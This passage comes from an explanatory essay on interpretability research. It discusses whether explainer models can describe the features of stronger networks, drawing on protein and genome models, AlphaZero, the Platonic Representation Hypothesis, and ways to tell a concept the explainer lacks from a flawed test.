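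Other researchers have found features that seem to matter but that they couldn't describe. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, suggest that features which help predict a protein's properties but have no known function may reflect unknown biological mechanisms. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* studied how well small antibody fragments withstand heat. Some features pointed to amino acids that nobody had linked to stability, and the researchers relied on manual expert analysis to interpret them. Biologists could test such a feature by changing the amino acid and measuring the fragment's melting temperature, even if they couldn't explain why the change mattered.

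Genome models pose the same problem because people can't tell what a stretch of DNA means by reading it. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (2026) explains that researchers therefore usually interpret a feature through indirect evidence, such as its overlap with known annotations. This works best for features that represent something already annotated.

These results are evidence against ranking explainers and networks on a single scale of capability. Claude didn't need to match ESM-2 at predicting amino acids, because it had learned a lot of biology and could put it into words. But biologists had spent decades collecting much of that knowledge, and there may be no counterpart to the Swiss-Prot protein database for the concepts behind a language model's newest abilities.

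### Do capable networks end up with the same concepts?

The match between AlphaZero's piece values and those in textbooks may be part of a general tendency. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if they differ in architecture and training data. If this is right, a very capable network's concepts might not be alien.

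If the hypothesis is right that networks become more alike as they improve, a strong network will tend to have more in common with another strong network than with a weak explainer. That would be a reason to choose a capable explainer.

Researchers also disagree about how much convergence there is. One common measure, mutual nearest neighbours, gives two networks the same inputs and finds the k inputs that each network represents most similarly to a given input x:

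overlap = average over x of |N_A(x) ∩ N_B(x)| / k

N_A(x) and N_B(x) are the sets of input x's ten nearest neighbours in networks A and B. If the sets share six neighbours, the overlap for x is 0.6. With 1,000 other inputs to choose from, chance would give an overlap of about 0.01.

Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tested whether such scores rise with network size partly by chance. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, while two with 48 layers have 2,304, so the best match between larger networks is likely to be higher by luck. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs to measure how high the scores would go by chance, then corrected for it. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports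 that, after this correction, scores for overall similarity mostly stopped rising with size, but neighbour overlap continued to rise. Larger networks agreed more about which inputs were close together, but generally no more about how far apart they were.

The correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting the best score across layers can remove the rising trend, so they consider overall convergence an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the networks are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) sets out a more modest reading, that networks may come to share a statistical model of whatever structure generates their data.

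Even if networks converge very strongly, a stronger one could still use concepts that a weaker explainer lacks. Convergence scores are averages over inputs, so they would hardly change if two networks differed only on the 1% of inputs that involve an ability the weaker one doesn't have.

*Structure tokens sharpen the feature vocabulary of protein language models* compared the features of two protein models, ESM-2 (650 million parameters) and ESM-3 (1.4 billion). It found that 78% of features matched, compared with 14.2% expected by chance, and that the shared features accounted for nearly all the information about protein function encoded in the models. This supports the idea that a weaker explainer would share most of the important features with a stronger network, but the two models belong to the same family, and one is only about twice the size of the other.

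Equally strong networks can also behave differently. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and looked at how each network answered the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. Two networks gave one reply a probability of around 90%, while the other two gave it less than 8% and strongly preferred another. Many players consider the two replies equally good, so the networks may have shared the relevant concepts and still preferred different moves.

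### Telling a hard concept from a bad test

A feature without a good description isn't necessarily alien. The explainer may lack the concept, the component may mix several concepts, or the examples may be misleading. All three problems can produce nearly the same score, as features of the numbers up to 100 show:

| Problem | What activates the feature | Description | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
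| Explainer lacks the concept | Primes | "Odd numbers not ending in 5" | 0.85 |
| Component mixes concepts | Primes and multiples of 10 | "Prime numbers" | 0.86 |
| Examples are misleading | Primes, but the explainer saw only those above 20 | "Prime numbers above 20" | 0.84 |

A failed explanation supports the parity claim only if the explainer failed because it lacks the concept. Misleading examples are the easiest other cause to rule out, since the same explainer should do better with a wider selection that includes 2, 7 and 13. But some features are active so rarely that there are few examples to add. Simon and Zou left out features for which they couldn't find at least 20 proteins with strong activation, so their median of 0.72 doesn't cover the rarest features, which may include some of the least familiar.

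If a component mixes concepts, splitting it into features should help. Simon and Zou found up to 2,548 features per layer that clearly matched a Swiss-Prot concept, but at most 46 neurons. These counts exaggerate the benefit because each layer has 10,240 features and only 320 neurons, so the proportions that matched were about 25% and 14%. The features did cover more concepts, 143 compared with 15. Since the network and the database were the same in both cases, many neurons must have lacked a match for reasons other than the difficulty of their concepts. However, Liu, Lei and colleagues, who developed a modified autoencoder called ProtSAE, report that single features in ordinary sparse autoencoders for protein models often still combine several concepts.

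If explanations of a feature still score badly after researchers have used a wider range of examples and tried to split the feature, they can compare explainers. If a strong explainer writes a description that is accurate on new examples and a weak one repeatedly fails to, the weak explainer probably lacks the concept. The researchers can then check whether it can learn the concept from more examples.

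The hardest case is a feature that every explainer fails to describe, because it might represent a concept nobody has or no concept at all. The AlphaZero students suggest a way to tell which. If training a student on examples of the feature helps it with new examples more than training on random examples does, the feature represents something learnable, even if nobody can put it into words.

### Explainers for the strongest language models

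Researchers usually choose an explainer far more capable than the network it explains, but there may be no such explainer for a developer's strongest model. To explain Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a verbaliser that began as a copy of the model. This was a practical choice and doesn't show whether an older Claude model could have found the same things.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* compared explainers smaller and larger than the network they explained, but only on easy questions about short texts, so it didn't test concepts that the smaller explainers lacked.

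Chess could provide that test. AlphaZero's developers can save versions throughout training, from beginner to superhuman. Schut and colleagues tried to teach each concept to the latest version that didn't yet know it, which was the strongest student available. Researchers could instead try a series of weaker versions and record how strong a student has to be to learn the concept. If the parity claim is right, concepts AlphaZero acquired late in training should require stronger students than those it acquired early, however many examples the students see. If much weaker versions could also learn the late concepts, the difficulty would lie in finding good examples, which is a problem for strong explainers too.
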